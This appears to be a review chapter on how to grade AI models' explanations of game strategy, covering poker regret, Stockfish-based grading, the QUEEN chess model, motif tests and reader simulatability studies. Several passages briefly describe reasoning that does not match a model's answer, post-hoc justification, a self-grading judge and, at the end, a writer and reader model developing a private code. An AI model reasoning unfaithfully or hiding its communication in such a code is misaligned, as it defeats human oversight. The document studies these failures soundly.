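A model can have zero regret and still reason incorrectly. DeepSeek-V3.1 always called, but its written reasoning put the chance of a bluff at one half, ignoring that an opponent bets less often with a J than with a K. It also concluded that calling was profitable, when at equilibrium calling gains nothing over folding.

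The right answer also depends on the opponent. In the tournament, players who bet in this game almost always held the K, so folding the Q was correct in practice. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed with the J against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time. An explanation of that bluff could be right about the equilibrium and still be bad advice against Llama.

When the opponent's strategy is known, a solver can compute the best response to it. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for programmed opponents in five games, scoring play from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 (perfect play, within sampling error) when it could read the opponent's program and 0.81 when it could not.

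Regret also misses errors in how often a player chooses each action. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always throws rock has zero regret against an opponent who mixes perfectly, but anyone who notices the habit can win every round. In the solved games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret. But when given the same prompt ten times, the model changed its answer in only 9% of the situations where the equilibrium mixes actions. An opponent who exploited this would have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal in these games. Still, "always call here" is a claim about frequency, and a grader needs the equilibrium probabilities to check it.

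Shadarevian and colleagues compared some of the written reasoning from the tournament with the solution, as in the three-card game. For most of the analysis, though, a language model rated how much the text discussed the opponent, the player's own cards and future play, not whether the reasoning was sound. Planning ahead was associated with larger winnings in games where later play mattered most, but reasoning about the opponent was not associated with larger winnings in games where the opponent mattered most.

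Exact solutions were available for 27 of the 50 games, though one had a negligible error. Most of the others were too large to solve on one machine, and sampling one of the hardest turned up millions of distinct states. These games also separated the models best. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 3.3 chips per game over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight most complex. The researchers could score decisions exactly in only two of the 16 hardest games, and for the largest games they had to rank the models by having them play each other.

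## Using a strong engine to grade the move, the line and the reason

In a chess middlegame, where no exact solution is available, an engine can check the recommended move and the predicted replies almost directly. Checking the reason takes an extra step because the engine outputs only moves and evaluations, not reasons.

### What an engine supplies

Stockfish, the highest-rated chess engine, takes a position and returns a score, a best move and a main line. The score is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one pawn. Chess websites use these scores to label moves as blunders. Stockfish doesn't label them itself, according to its documentation.

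Hebbar and colleagues measured how much this output helps a language model explain moves. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of chess tools that included Stockfish and compared its commentary with and without them. The tools raised its F1 score from 12.5 to 97.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, where a high score means that the commentary criticises most of the bad moves and few of the good ones. The share of false statements fell from 22% to 9%. But the commentary still covered only 44% of the points that experts had made about the same moves, almost the same as without the tools, so a model can judge moves correctly and still leave out most of the reasons. The tools did raise coverage for two other models, from 45% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 30% to 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

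Stockfish's verdicts are less certain than those of an endgame table. It saves time by discarding moves that look poor. At a search depth of 50, version 15.1 searched about 1.5 moves per turn on average, out of the 20 to 40 usually available, and it sometimes misses short checkmates as a result. A grader needs the scores of several moves to check a comparison, but asking for them all at once makes the engine's choice of best move less reliable because it spends part of its search on the others.

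### From a score to a winning chance

Lichess converts centipawns into something easier to interpret:

> winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × cp))

Here cp is the score from the player's point of view. A score of 0 gives 50%, and the curve flattens as the score grows, so the same loss matters less to a player who is already winning. The table applies the formula to a player who loses 300 centipawns. Its last column shows how many centipawns the player would have to lose for the winning chance to fall by 10 percentage points.

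| Score before | Winning chance before | Winning chance after losing 300 | Drop in points | Loss that costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 24.9% | 25.1 | 110 |
| +300 | 75.1% | 50.0% | 25.1 | 131 |
| +600 | 90.1% | 75.1% | 15.0 | 222 |
| +900 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 6.4 | 396 |

A player at +900 is roughly a queen ahead and can lose three pawns' worth of advantage without much risk. In a level game, the same loss is a blunder. It would be wrong to explain both moves as equally bad just because the engine's score fell by the same amount.

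The formula for converting an engine's score into a winning chance depends on who is playing. Lichess bases its formula on games between players rated about 2300. Stockfish scales its scores so that +100 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong engine and 0 means an almost certain draw. Lichess gives 59% and 50% for the same two scores. If each side had a 50% chance of winning at 0, there would be no draws, so the Lichess figure makes more sense as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win. Stockfish's expected score at +100 is about 75%, compared with 59% on Lichess, if it draws nearly all the games it doesn't win. An explanation that calls +100 "a slight edge" could therefore be fair for a game between strong amateurs but misleading for one between engines.

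### Grading the move and the line

Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton University used engine scores to grade QUEEN, the chess model they present in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. QUEEN combines a small language model with a network from the Leela Chess Zero family, which plays very strongly but produces no text. The language model uses the network's internal signals as it writes.

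QUEEN first trained on several thousand explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then on its own analysis for seven rounds. In each round, it explained the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model merged those texts into an explanation of the original position. QUEEN trained on the merged text only if that text's main line was better than QUEEN's previous one.

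The researchers grade explanations on accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They measure accuracy by how well the model plays. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of varying strength, which gave it a rating on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. QUEEN reached 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. With so few games, sampling error could move a rating by 100 points or more either way, but the gap between QUEEN and the other two models is much larger.

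Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then. On chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has an estimated rating of 1996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1867 after 11. Those ratings are for slow games, so they aren't directly comparable with QUEEN's.

To assess substantiation, the researchers check the main line that the model predicts. They define a mistake as a move that lowers the expected winning chance by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's best move. This threshold is lower than that of Lichess, which calls a drop of 10 to 20 points an inaccuracy and a drop of 20 to 30 a mistake. The no-mistake rate is the share of predicted lines that contain no mistakes. The researchers measured it on 1,000 tactical puzzles, where only one sequence of moves gains an advantage, and on 1,000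 general positions from human games.

| Model | Puzzles: first move sound | Puzzles: whole line sound | General: first move sound | General: whole line sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |

QUEEN leads in every column, but its advantage comes from the first move. Dividing the whole-line rate by the first-move rate shows how often a line that starts with a good move stays good to the end. In the puzzles, that share is 75% for QUEEN, 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. In general positions, it is 69% for QUEEN and 71% for the other two. QUEEN's share may be lower because it gets the first move right in harder positions, where the continuation is harder too. Even so, the numbers don't show that it analyses consequences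 better than the general models.

A model can also easily get a high no-mistake rate for reasons that have little to do with how well it explains. A short line has fewer moves that could be mistakes than a long one. The ten-point allowance also applies to each move separately, so a line in which a player gives away nine points three times still passes.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored each explanation's coherence from 1 to 5. It received Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic check of the explanation's own line. "Structure" covers the moves and variations discussed, and "concepts" covers whether terms such as "fork" or "outpost" fit the position.

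| Model | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B, a small chess model | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN is by far the strongest player but comes fourth on concepts, behind Luna, which has a rating of only 1822. C1-4B lost all 32 of its games and still scored 4.94 for fluency. Sol was the judge and graded its own explanations, which is a reason for caution about its lead, but QUEEN also trails Gemini by half a point.

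One of QUEEN's published explanations shows what a low concept score can mean. It recommends a reasonable queen move and gives a plausible line, but it describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Checking the move and the line would not catch this error. QUEEN's training would not catch it either, because it filters the merged explanations by their main lines and does not test the words around them. Bhaskar and colleagues say this is why invented patterns can pass from one round to the next.

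### Should playing strength count?

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that an explanation is only as good as the move it explains. They have a point, since a clear argument for a blunder will mislead the player who follows it. But if Stockfish were the grader, its own output would score almost perfectly on accuracy and substantiation without containing a sentence of explanation. Two of the three criteria therefore measure something that can accompany an explanation but isn't the explanation itself.

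Playing strength also seems to depend little on where the prose came from. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Sol's initial explanations with sentences a program assembled from templates. After three rounds of further training, that version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the original at the same stage. The difference is small for a sample of only 32 games, but there is no sign that better-written explanations make a better player.

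There is more direct evidence that a model can play well without reasoning well. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained versions of a small language model on different chess data and then rewarded them for correct answers. One version learned to name the best move immediately. Another learned to write out the best line for both sides, followed by the expected change in score. The two ended up about equally strong, but the first often gave an answer that did not follow from the reasoning it had just written, while the second's answers were mostly consistent with its reasoning.

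Dionisopoulos and colleagues used a language model to judge only whether the first version's written reasoning matched its final answer. They call the reasoning unfaithful, which is a broader claim than the one they tested. A mismatch is still damaging, and a rating would not reveal it.

QUEEN's designers worried about a similar problem, that the language model might copy Leela's preferred move and justify it afterwards. They tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and it chose a different move from Leela's in 54% of them. This shows that QUEEN isn't just copying Leela's choice, but it doesn't show that the written reasons produced QUEEN's choice.

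Some of a strong network's knowledge may also get lost when a system puts it into words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares two versions of a system in which a language model works with a chess program. The language model receives the program's output as internal signals in one version and as text in the other. The text version did worse, especially on tasks that required keeping track of several steps. The study calls this loss "verbalization debt", and Bhaskar and colleagues use the same term for the gap in strength between QUEEN and Leela. If they are right, a drop in strength after a model starts explaining itself is evidence of how hard chess knowledge is to verbalise, but it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

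Playing strength works better as a condition for grading an explanation than as part of the grade. A grader can first discard explanations of bad moves and then assess the reasons given for the rest. Alternatively, the grader can supply the move, as Hebbar and colleagues do, so that a model that explains well but plays badly isn't penalised twice for its play.

### Turning a reason into a test

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use an engine to grade the reason for a move. They treat the reason as a claim about what becomes true after a good move but not after a weaker one. The language model has to write this claim as a motif, a short program that takes a chess position and returns yes or no. A motif might check whether the player to move has more material, or whether an enemy bishop has no safe squares.

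The test uses 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move gives a modest advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and the alternative scores at least 75 centipawns less. In winning chances the difference can be as small as 7 points, so some of the weaker moves would not even count as mistakes in QUEEN's test. Stockfish then plays on from both moves to produce three kinds of position:

- Positives follow the best move and keep its advantage.
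- Negatives follow the weaker move and lack the advantage.
- Nearby negatives start with the best move and follow a good line for a while, until the player chooses a weaker move and loses the advantage.

The model gets four positives and four negatives before it writes its motif. The grader then runs the program on 24 new positions, eight of each of three kinds, and calculates the share of correct answers for each kind. The motif's score is the lowest share. A motif that always answers yes scores 0, because it is wrong about every negative.

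Nearby negatives help identify motifs that depend on incidental features of a position. For example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the ordinary negatives. But the pawn is also on d6 in the nearby negatives, where the advantage is gone, so it cannot be what makes the position good.

The even-total rule for Nim fails the same test. The examples are the positions a player can leave after moving from piles of 3, 4 and 5. Every winning move leaves an even total, so the rule is right about 100% of the positives. Seven of the eleven losing first moves leave an odd total, so it is right about 64% of those negatives. The nearby negatives come from the position reached when the player makes the right first move and the opponent then takes 3 from the pile of 5. The piles are now 1, 4 and 2, and six of the seven legal moves lose. Three of those six leave an even total,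 so the rule is right about only 50%. Its score is the lowest of these three rates, 0.50, while the binary-sum rule scores 1. If the model had been given only negatives with odd totals, the even-total rule would have looked perfect.

### How well language models did

When Press and Golubev simply asked eight models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 0.031 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.173 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the motifs described surface details. One from Claude Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. One from Fable 5 checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. Both fit the positions the model had seen but were wrong about every nearby negative. Exceptions included a GPT-5.5 motif about an advanced white bishop attacking a square next to the black king, which scored 0.875.

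Their own method, BinProp, has the language model build a collection of general motifs in advance. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program tests it on 100,000 positions where the player to move is better and 100,000 where that player is worse. For example, the player to move has more material in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between the two rates exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. After 100 proposals, it uses the collection to explain individual moves, choosing up to three motifs that fit the positive and negative examples it has seen.

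With BinProp, the average scores ranged from 0.174 for Qwen3.5 to 0.296 for Fable 5, which went from last place to first. All eight models improved, although the 95% interval for DeepSeek's gain included zero. The comparison is uneven because ideas can be tested on 200,000 scored positions with BinProp but not with direct prompting. However, direct prompting is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot why a move is good.

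BinProp's formula for choosing among the collected motifs seems to matter less than the collection. For four models, picking at random among the motifs that fit the eight visible positions worked about as well as the formula. Ignoring those positions worked much worse, with Qwen3.5's score falling from about 0.18 to 0.02. The collections also held better reasons than the ones BinProp selected. Choosing the best of all eight models' selected motifs for each move, with the answers known, would have given an average of 0.66.

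A program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 0.35, so all these averages are less impressive than they look. The score is the lowest of three shares, and for a coin-tosser that is usually two to four correct answers out of eight. Real motifs can do worse than a coin-tosser because positions from the same line resemble each other. A motif about a pawn on d6 tends to give the same answer for all of them, so when it is wrong about the nearby negatives, it is often wrong about all eight and scores 0.

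A few high scores among many zeros can produce an average of 0.30, so that average doesn't mean every motif is worse than a coin toss. But it does make methods harder to compare, because a method could raise its average by producing motifs that vary from position to position for irrelevant reasons. Higher scores are therefore meaningful only if separate evidence shows that the motifs behind them are better.

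### Do higher scores mean better reasons?

Press and Golubev offer two kinds of evidence. In the first, fifteen titled chess players compared explanations without knowing their scores or which method had produced them. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, one from each method. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger than the other.

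| Questions | Choices | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 60.8% | 49.8–71.5% |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 68.4% | 51.4–84.0% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 77.5% | 52.9–95.2% |

The result is in the expected direction, and thirteen of the fifteen players chose the higher-scoring explanation more often than not. But the interval for all questions includes an even split, and the one for unanimous questions ranges from a bare majority to almost complete agreement. Two players who answered the same question agreed only 63% of the time, so their choices would have been hard to predict with any measure.

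The effect of the score is also hard to separate from the effect of the method. Players preferred BinProp's explanations 59.9% of the time, nearly the same rate as for higher-scoring ones, so they may have been responding to something else about BinProp's explanations, such as their greater generality. Some evidence against this is that the preference for higher-scoring explanations grew with the score gap. On questions with at least 75% agreement, players preferred the higher-scoring explanation 64% of the time when the scores differed by at least 0.25, and 77% of the time when they differed by at least 0.75. The study measured which explanation experts found more convincing, not whether anyone played better after reading one.

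The second kind of evidence is about choosing moves. Press and Golubev repeatedly drew sets of ten motifs and used each set to build a simple program that scores a position by adding up the weights of the motifs that are true. They then gave each program pairs of continuations from the same position, one after Stockfish's best move and one after a weaker alternative. Programs built from sets with higher motif scores matched Stockfish's choice more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

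That result makes it unlikely that higher scores come only from random variation. But the two tests overlap, which weakens the result as evidence of chess understanding. A motif's score depends partly on how well it separates positions that follow the best move from positions that follow a weaker one, and the move-choice test measures much the same distinction. A stronger test would use the motifs to choose moves in full games.

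### Other games

Press and Golubev applied the same method to Go, draughts and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, with a suitable engine for each game.

| Game | Direct prompting | BinProp | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.031–0.173 | 0.174–0.296 | 8 of 8 |
| Go | 0.051–0.245 | 0.149–0.314 | 8 of 8 |
| Draughts | 0.130–0.425 | 0.241–0.528 | 7 of 8 |
| Shogi | 0.086–0.300 | 0.233–0.336 | 8 of 8 |

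In Go, directly prompted models again relied on details such as three black stones on a particular stretch of the board, while BinProp found motifs about territory and groups of stones in danger of capture. In draughts, only Fable 5's score fell, from 0.355 to 0.241, although it was BinProp's best model in both chess and Go. In shogi, the gains were often small, and GPT-5.5 improved by only 0.016. The test clearly carries over to other games that have a strong engine, but BinProp's large advantage in chess does so less reliably.

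### What the motif score leaves out

The score applies to a program, but most people want an explanation in prose. BinProp writes its prose afterwards, and that text doesn't affect the score. To grade ordinary explanations, Press and Golubev had a language model translate them into code. Prose explanations from four models scored between 0.04 and 0.10 this way. Some of those low scores may reflect bad reasons, but others may come from the translation or from reasons that don't fit the format. For example, a plan such as "if Black defends the pawn, switch to the other wing" depends on what Black does next, so a yes-or-no question about a single position can't capture it.

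A program can also score well without being easy to understand. Nineteen of Fable 5's twenty chess motifs combine several ideas, and one is called "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge". This motif holds in many good positions for different reasons, which helps it generalise but makes it a poor explanation of why a particular move works. Parfenova found the opposite problem in language models' own endgame explanations, where familiar chess terms made the chosen move easier to guess but not reliably more correct.

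Press and Golubev also supply the continuations, so the test doesn't show whether a model could have worked them out. They did this to separate the quality of a reason from the ability to calculate. The no-mistake rate has the opposite limitation, because it tests the calculated line but not the reason. Someone who relies on a model for unaided advice needs both the line and the reason to be sound.

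The choice of positions excludes many common chess explanations. Press and Golubev leave out forced checkmates and keep only quiet positions, where neither king is in check and no piece is in immediate danger. By the time a position is quiet, a fork has already won its piece, so a motif can detect the extra material but not the fork. A reason that is right only in the position on the board, such as an unusual sacrifice, will also score poorly because it doesn't generalise.

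Finally, a motif that generalises need not be the engine's reason. Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's reasoning. Stockfish searches millions of positions and scores them with a neural network, and a motif such as "the enemy king has fewer defenders" may have no counterpart in that process. The motif may even be a side effect of the advantage rather than its cause.

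## Whether a reader can recover the strategy from the text

Graders can also give an explanation to a person or a reader model and score the moves that reader makes, which avoids splitting the prose into claims or translating it into code. One version measures whether the reader plays better with the text than without it. Another checks whether the reader can name the move the text is about, even if that move is bad. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, since a clear argument for a blunder makes the blunder easy to identify but leads the reader to play worse.

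### Playing from a description

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested whether a written description of an engine's strategy helps a player solve chess puzzles. Covering every position the player might face would take far too long, so they started from a pruned tree of moves. The tree contains only Stockfish's best move at each of the player's turns and Stockfish's three highest-ranked replies at each of the opponent's turns. For a puzzle with two moves by the player and one by the opponent, the tree has seven moves.

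A language model receives the position and the tree and writes a short description for another player. The reader sees this description at every turn, and the grading goes as follows:

1. The reader makes a move.
2. Stockfish picks the opponent's three best replies.
3. The reader answers each reply, and Stockfish scores the three resulting positions.
4. Play continues from the position that is worst for the reader, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends.

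The grade is Stockfish's score for the final position, converted to a winning chance with the Lichess formula.

Cui and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show why the main line is not enough. A player who moves second follows a fixed list of priorities: win, block a win, take the centre, take a corner, take a side. Against an opponent who opens in the centre, the player draws by following the list. If the opponent opens in a corner instead, the player takes the centre, the opponent takes the opposite corner, and the player, still following the list, takes a third corner. That move threatens a line through the centre, so the opponent blocks it by taking the last corner. The opponent now holds three corners and threatens to complete two lines, and the player can block only one. Taking a side square instead of the third corner would have held the draw.

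The list is exploitable, meaning an opponent who knows it can beat it. Exploitability measures how badly a strategy does against the opponent best suited to defeat it. Computing it exactly for a chess player would require knowing the player's move in every position that could arise. Following the worst of three replies takes much less work but can miss a more damaging reply, so the reader's true worst result may be lower than the grade but not higher.

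The tree and the test also use the same engine rankings. As long as readers play the recommended moves, they face only replies that the writer saw in the tree. The test therefore measures whether the text conveys prepared answers, not whether the reader understood the position well enough to meet a fourth reply.

### What the description added

The main experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles and two OpenAI models from 2025 as players: the reasoning model o3 and the weaker open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Some players got concept keywords, the themes that Lichess users attach to a puzzle, such as "fork". The table includes only descriptions written by o3.

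| What the player had | o3 playing | gpt-oss-120b playing |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Description based on the tree, then revised | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Raw tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible (Stockfish's moves) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The tree-based description closed 75% of the gap between o3's unaided play and the best possible score. When o3 reviewed and corrected its own moves without a description, it reached only 0.698, which suggests that longer thinking alone does not explain the improvement.

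It is less clear that the reasons in the description helped. The raw tree lists moves without giving reasons for them, and it closed 90% of the gap. The descriptions also name the moves, so a reader can follow them without understanding why they work. Cui and colleagues did not isolate the value of the reasons, which would require giving every reader the tree and only some of them the prose. gpt-oss-120b did better with the revised description than with the tree, which is the best hint that prose adds something. But the difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and the prose may have been easier to read than a data file.

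Prose has an advantage over a move tree in length. For one puzzle, the tree grew from 3 moves to 11 when it included five opponent replies instead of one, while the description only about doubled in length. For some puzzles, a tree with six replies per turn was too long for o3 to read.

Keywords alone did not help o3. Knowing that a position contains a fork doesn't tell a player which piece should give it. Having a weak chess player expand the keywords into prose made o3 play worse. With gpt-oss-120b as the writer, o3's score fell to 0.519, well below its unaided score. In one puzzle, both writers recommended a capture with Black's queen, but Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king. When o3 expanded the keywords for gpt-oss-120b, the score rose from 0.195 to 0.475, but Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added concrete moves of its own. The grade therefore partly reflected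 o3's skill at chess rather than how well it described the concepts.

Having the writer model criticise and rewrite its own description up to three times had similarly mixed effects. Revision helped when o3 wrote from the tree, but not when it wrote from only the keywords. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote its descriptions of the tree, o3's score fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In a printed example, the first version correctly said that Black comes out ahead. The rewritten version was several times longer and recommended the same correct first move, but wrongly concluded that Black's game was essentially lost.

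A description can also score well despite containing a false statement. For the same puzzle, one of o3's descriptions says that the king captures a knight on d6, but the piece is a rook. The recommended moves are all correct, so the mistake does not mislead a reader about what to play and should not lower the score.

### Students and o3 as readers

Cui and colleagues then repeated the test with 30 university students, using 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles with no description, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. The puzzles rotated between these conditions across three groups of students. The best possible score was 0.722.

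| Reader | Opponent replies tested | No description | Book's text | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Best reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Students | Three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | Best reply only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |
| o3 | Three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

The book and o3's text each helped both students and o3. On the main line, both gained more from o3's text, and o3 played perfectly with it. When side lines were also counted, students gained more from the book, while o3 still gained more from its own text.

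Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that people and language models benefit from different descriptions. The evidence for that is thin. The students' scores with the two texts differ by only 0.018 when three replies count. If the reported spread of about 0.125 is the variation between students, each average has a standard error of about 0.023, so the reversal could easily be chance. The book did come out ahead in all three chess-rating groups of students, which is somewhat reassuring.

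For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that a queen sacrifice works because a knight fork wins the queen back. For the same puzzle, o3 goes through three replies and mistakes a knight for a pawn. Students who understand the fork may be able to handle replies that the book leaves out. That would explain why side lines hurt the book's readers less, but the study did not test this.

The students' scores also understate the effect of mistakes that would have led to further mistakes. The students submitted moves for a prepared set of positions, so nobody could ask them to play on after a wrong move. Grading stopped at the wrong move, and Cui and colleagues applied the same rule to o3.

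### Naming the move

Parfenova had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in 200 endgame puzzles and explain them in one of three styles: briefly, as a calculation, or as a lesson. A program then masked the explanations by deleting chess notation and other direct mentions of the move. A reader model saw the position and the masked text and had to name the move.

A reader's guess can be compared with either the move GPT-4.1-mini chose or the solution to the puzzle. When GPT-4.1-mini read its own masked explanations, it named the move it had chosen 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style, and the solution 6% to 9% of the time.

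Parfenova concludes that explanations communicate the model's choice much better than they communicate the correct one. A good explanation should do that when the choice is wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's moves matched the solution in only 7% to 10% of puzzles, so perfectly clear explanations of them would lead a perfect reader to the solution about that often. The low figure for the correct choice therefore reflects the model's chess and is almost no evidence about the quality of its explanations. Only 42% to 59% of its moves were legal, so a reader could get credit for recovering an illegal move.

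Other readers did much worse. Llama-3.3-70B recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move from the same texts 7% to 8% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 6% to 10%. Parfenova then tested both models on 50 of the puzzles, using several versions of the prompt. The table shows how often each model named the move on its first attempt. Strict masking is the version used so far, and maximal masking also removes references to squares, pieces and pawn promotion.

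| What the reader saw | Llama: writer's move | Llama: solution | Qwen: writer's move | Qwen: solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and strictly masked text | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Position and maximally masked text | 7.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Position and text from another puzzle | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked text | 68.0% | 11.3% | 73.7% | 11.3% |

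Nearly all the information these readers could use was in the words the mask removed. The masked text raised the rate at which they recovered the writer's move by one to three percentage points, and the intervals for that gain include zero. Both readers also returned no usable move in about half or more of the cases unless the text was unmasked, and those cases count as failures. But missing answers don't explain the low rates, because Llama answered almost every time in the run with all 200 puzzles and still recovered fewer than one move in twelve.

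Longer texts did not make the strategy easier to recover. The calculations averaged 146 words and the brief explanations 44, yet GPT-4.1-mini recovered its move slightly less often from the calculations.

### Irrelevant text is not a neutral comparison

Text from another puzzle can be a poor baseline because, despite having the right style and vocabulary, it can make a model less accurate than it is with no text. In a further experiment, Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B assign a probability to every legal move in 50 puzzles. With only the position, the solution was among the model's three most probable moves in 42% of the puzzles used for brief explanations. Adding a brief explanation from another puzzle cut this to 26%. Calculations from another puzzle cut the figure from 40% to 22%, and lessons cut it from 36% to 30%, though the drop for lessons could be chance.

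Irrelevant explanations can therefore do harm, so using them as the only baseline can make a useless explanation look helpful. The real brief explanations, when maximally masked, left the solution in the top three 36% of the time, which is ten points better than with irrelevant text but six points worse than with no text.

The same result suggests that a reader who cannot tell that an explanation is about a different situation may play worse after reading it as advice, even if it sounds sensible.

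### Leaked answers

Masking is supposed to stop the reader from copying the answer, but it is hard to separate the answer from the reason for it. For example, in Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5, an explanation might say "take 2 from the pile of 3, because that leaves 1, 4 and 5". If the mask deletes only "take 2 from the pile of 3", the reader can still work out the move by subtraction. A stricter mask would also delete the remaining pile sizes, which are a true and relevant part of the reason.

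Chess has the same problem. Parfenova checked 60 masked explanations for leftover clues and found some in 57% of those with strict masking, mainly words about promoting a pawn. Maximal masking removed every clue that the check could detect. But in a pawn ending, promotion is often the entire purpose of a move, so hiding it may also remove the best reason for the move.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust the score for leakage and leave the text intact. In their test, a reader model predicts another model's answer to a question, with and without the other model's explanation. An explanation leaks if the reader can name the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers calculate how much the explanations improve the reader's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results with equal weight.

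Suppose that 90 explanations out of 100 leak and raise accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the other ten don't help. The ordinary average gain is 36 points, and the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 20. The adjustment reduces the credit for leaks but doesn't eliminate it, since all 20 points may come from copied answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) similarly objects that it is unclear how averaging the groups solves the problem.

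Leaking the answer is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one set of questions and 97% in another. Their check would miss many leaks in chess because it tests the explanation without the board. "The king takes the rook" doesn't identify a square on its own, but it may fit only one legal move in the position.

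Two other designs avoid masking. In *Translate Policy to Language* (2025), the model that writes the explanation never sees the decision, so it cannot restate it, but it also has to guess what it is explaining. *Evaluating Explanations* gives a student model explanations during training and withholds them during the test. For strategy, the student would read explanations of some positions and then play others, which is closer to what a chess pupil does. It could still use a sound principle in the new positions, but not a leaked move.

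### A grade for a text and its reader

GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves about five times as often as Llama and Qwen did from the same explanations. It may have understood its own phrasing better, or it may have looked at the position and chosen the same move again without using the text. Showing it the position alone would have separated these possibilities, but Parfenova ran that control only with Llama and Qwen. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery rate of 38% to 40% therefore doesn't measure what the explanations conveyed.

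Readers also differ in how well they can use a correct text. Cui and colleagues repeated their playing test in Chinese chess, where o3 is much weaker. In 50 positions, it scored 0.083 unaided, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the raw tree. The best possible score was 0.651. The tree showed the best moves in both games, but it closed only 65% of the gap between the unaided and best possible scores in Chinese chess, compared with 90% in ordinary chess. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 treats the tree as a hint and still relies on its own judgement. An equally good description would therefore get a lower grade in Chinese chess because o3 is less able to use it.

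A very capable reader causes the opposite difficulty, because it may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had reader models predict how another model would classify short texts, such as film reviews. Given only the task and the category names, the readers were right more than 70% of the time on several datasets, and explanations usually changed few of their predictions. To stop readers from solving the task themselves, the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1". The best-scoring "explanation" then just revealed which category each label stood for.

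Several of their recommendations would carry over to strategy. One is to include a baseline that contains only the answer, which in chess would be the bare move. Another is to use several readers and report each one separately. They also recommend including extra cases in which the model was wrong. A strong chess player will often find a good move without help, so naming it proves little about the text. If the same player correctly names a bad move after reading a masked explanation, the explanation probably conveyed something about that choice. (Their own readers were fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger readers might make more use of explanations.)

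A writer and a reader that are trained together may also develop a private code. *Evaluating Explanations* gives the example of a writer that ends up producing a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other. The reader would predict every answer perfectly, but nobody else would learn anything from the text.

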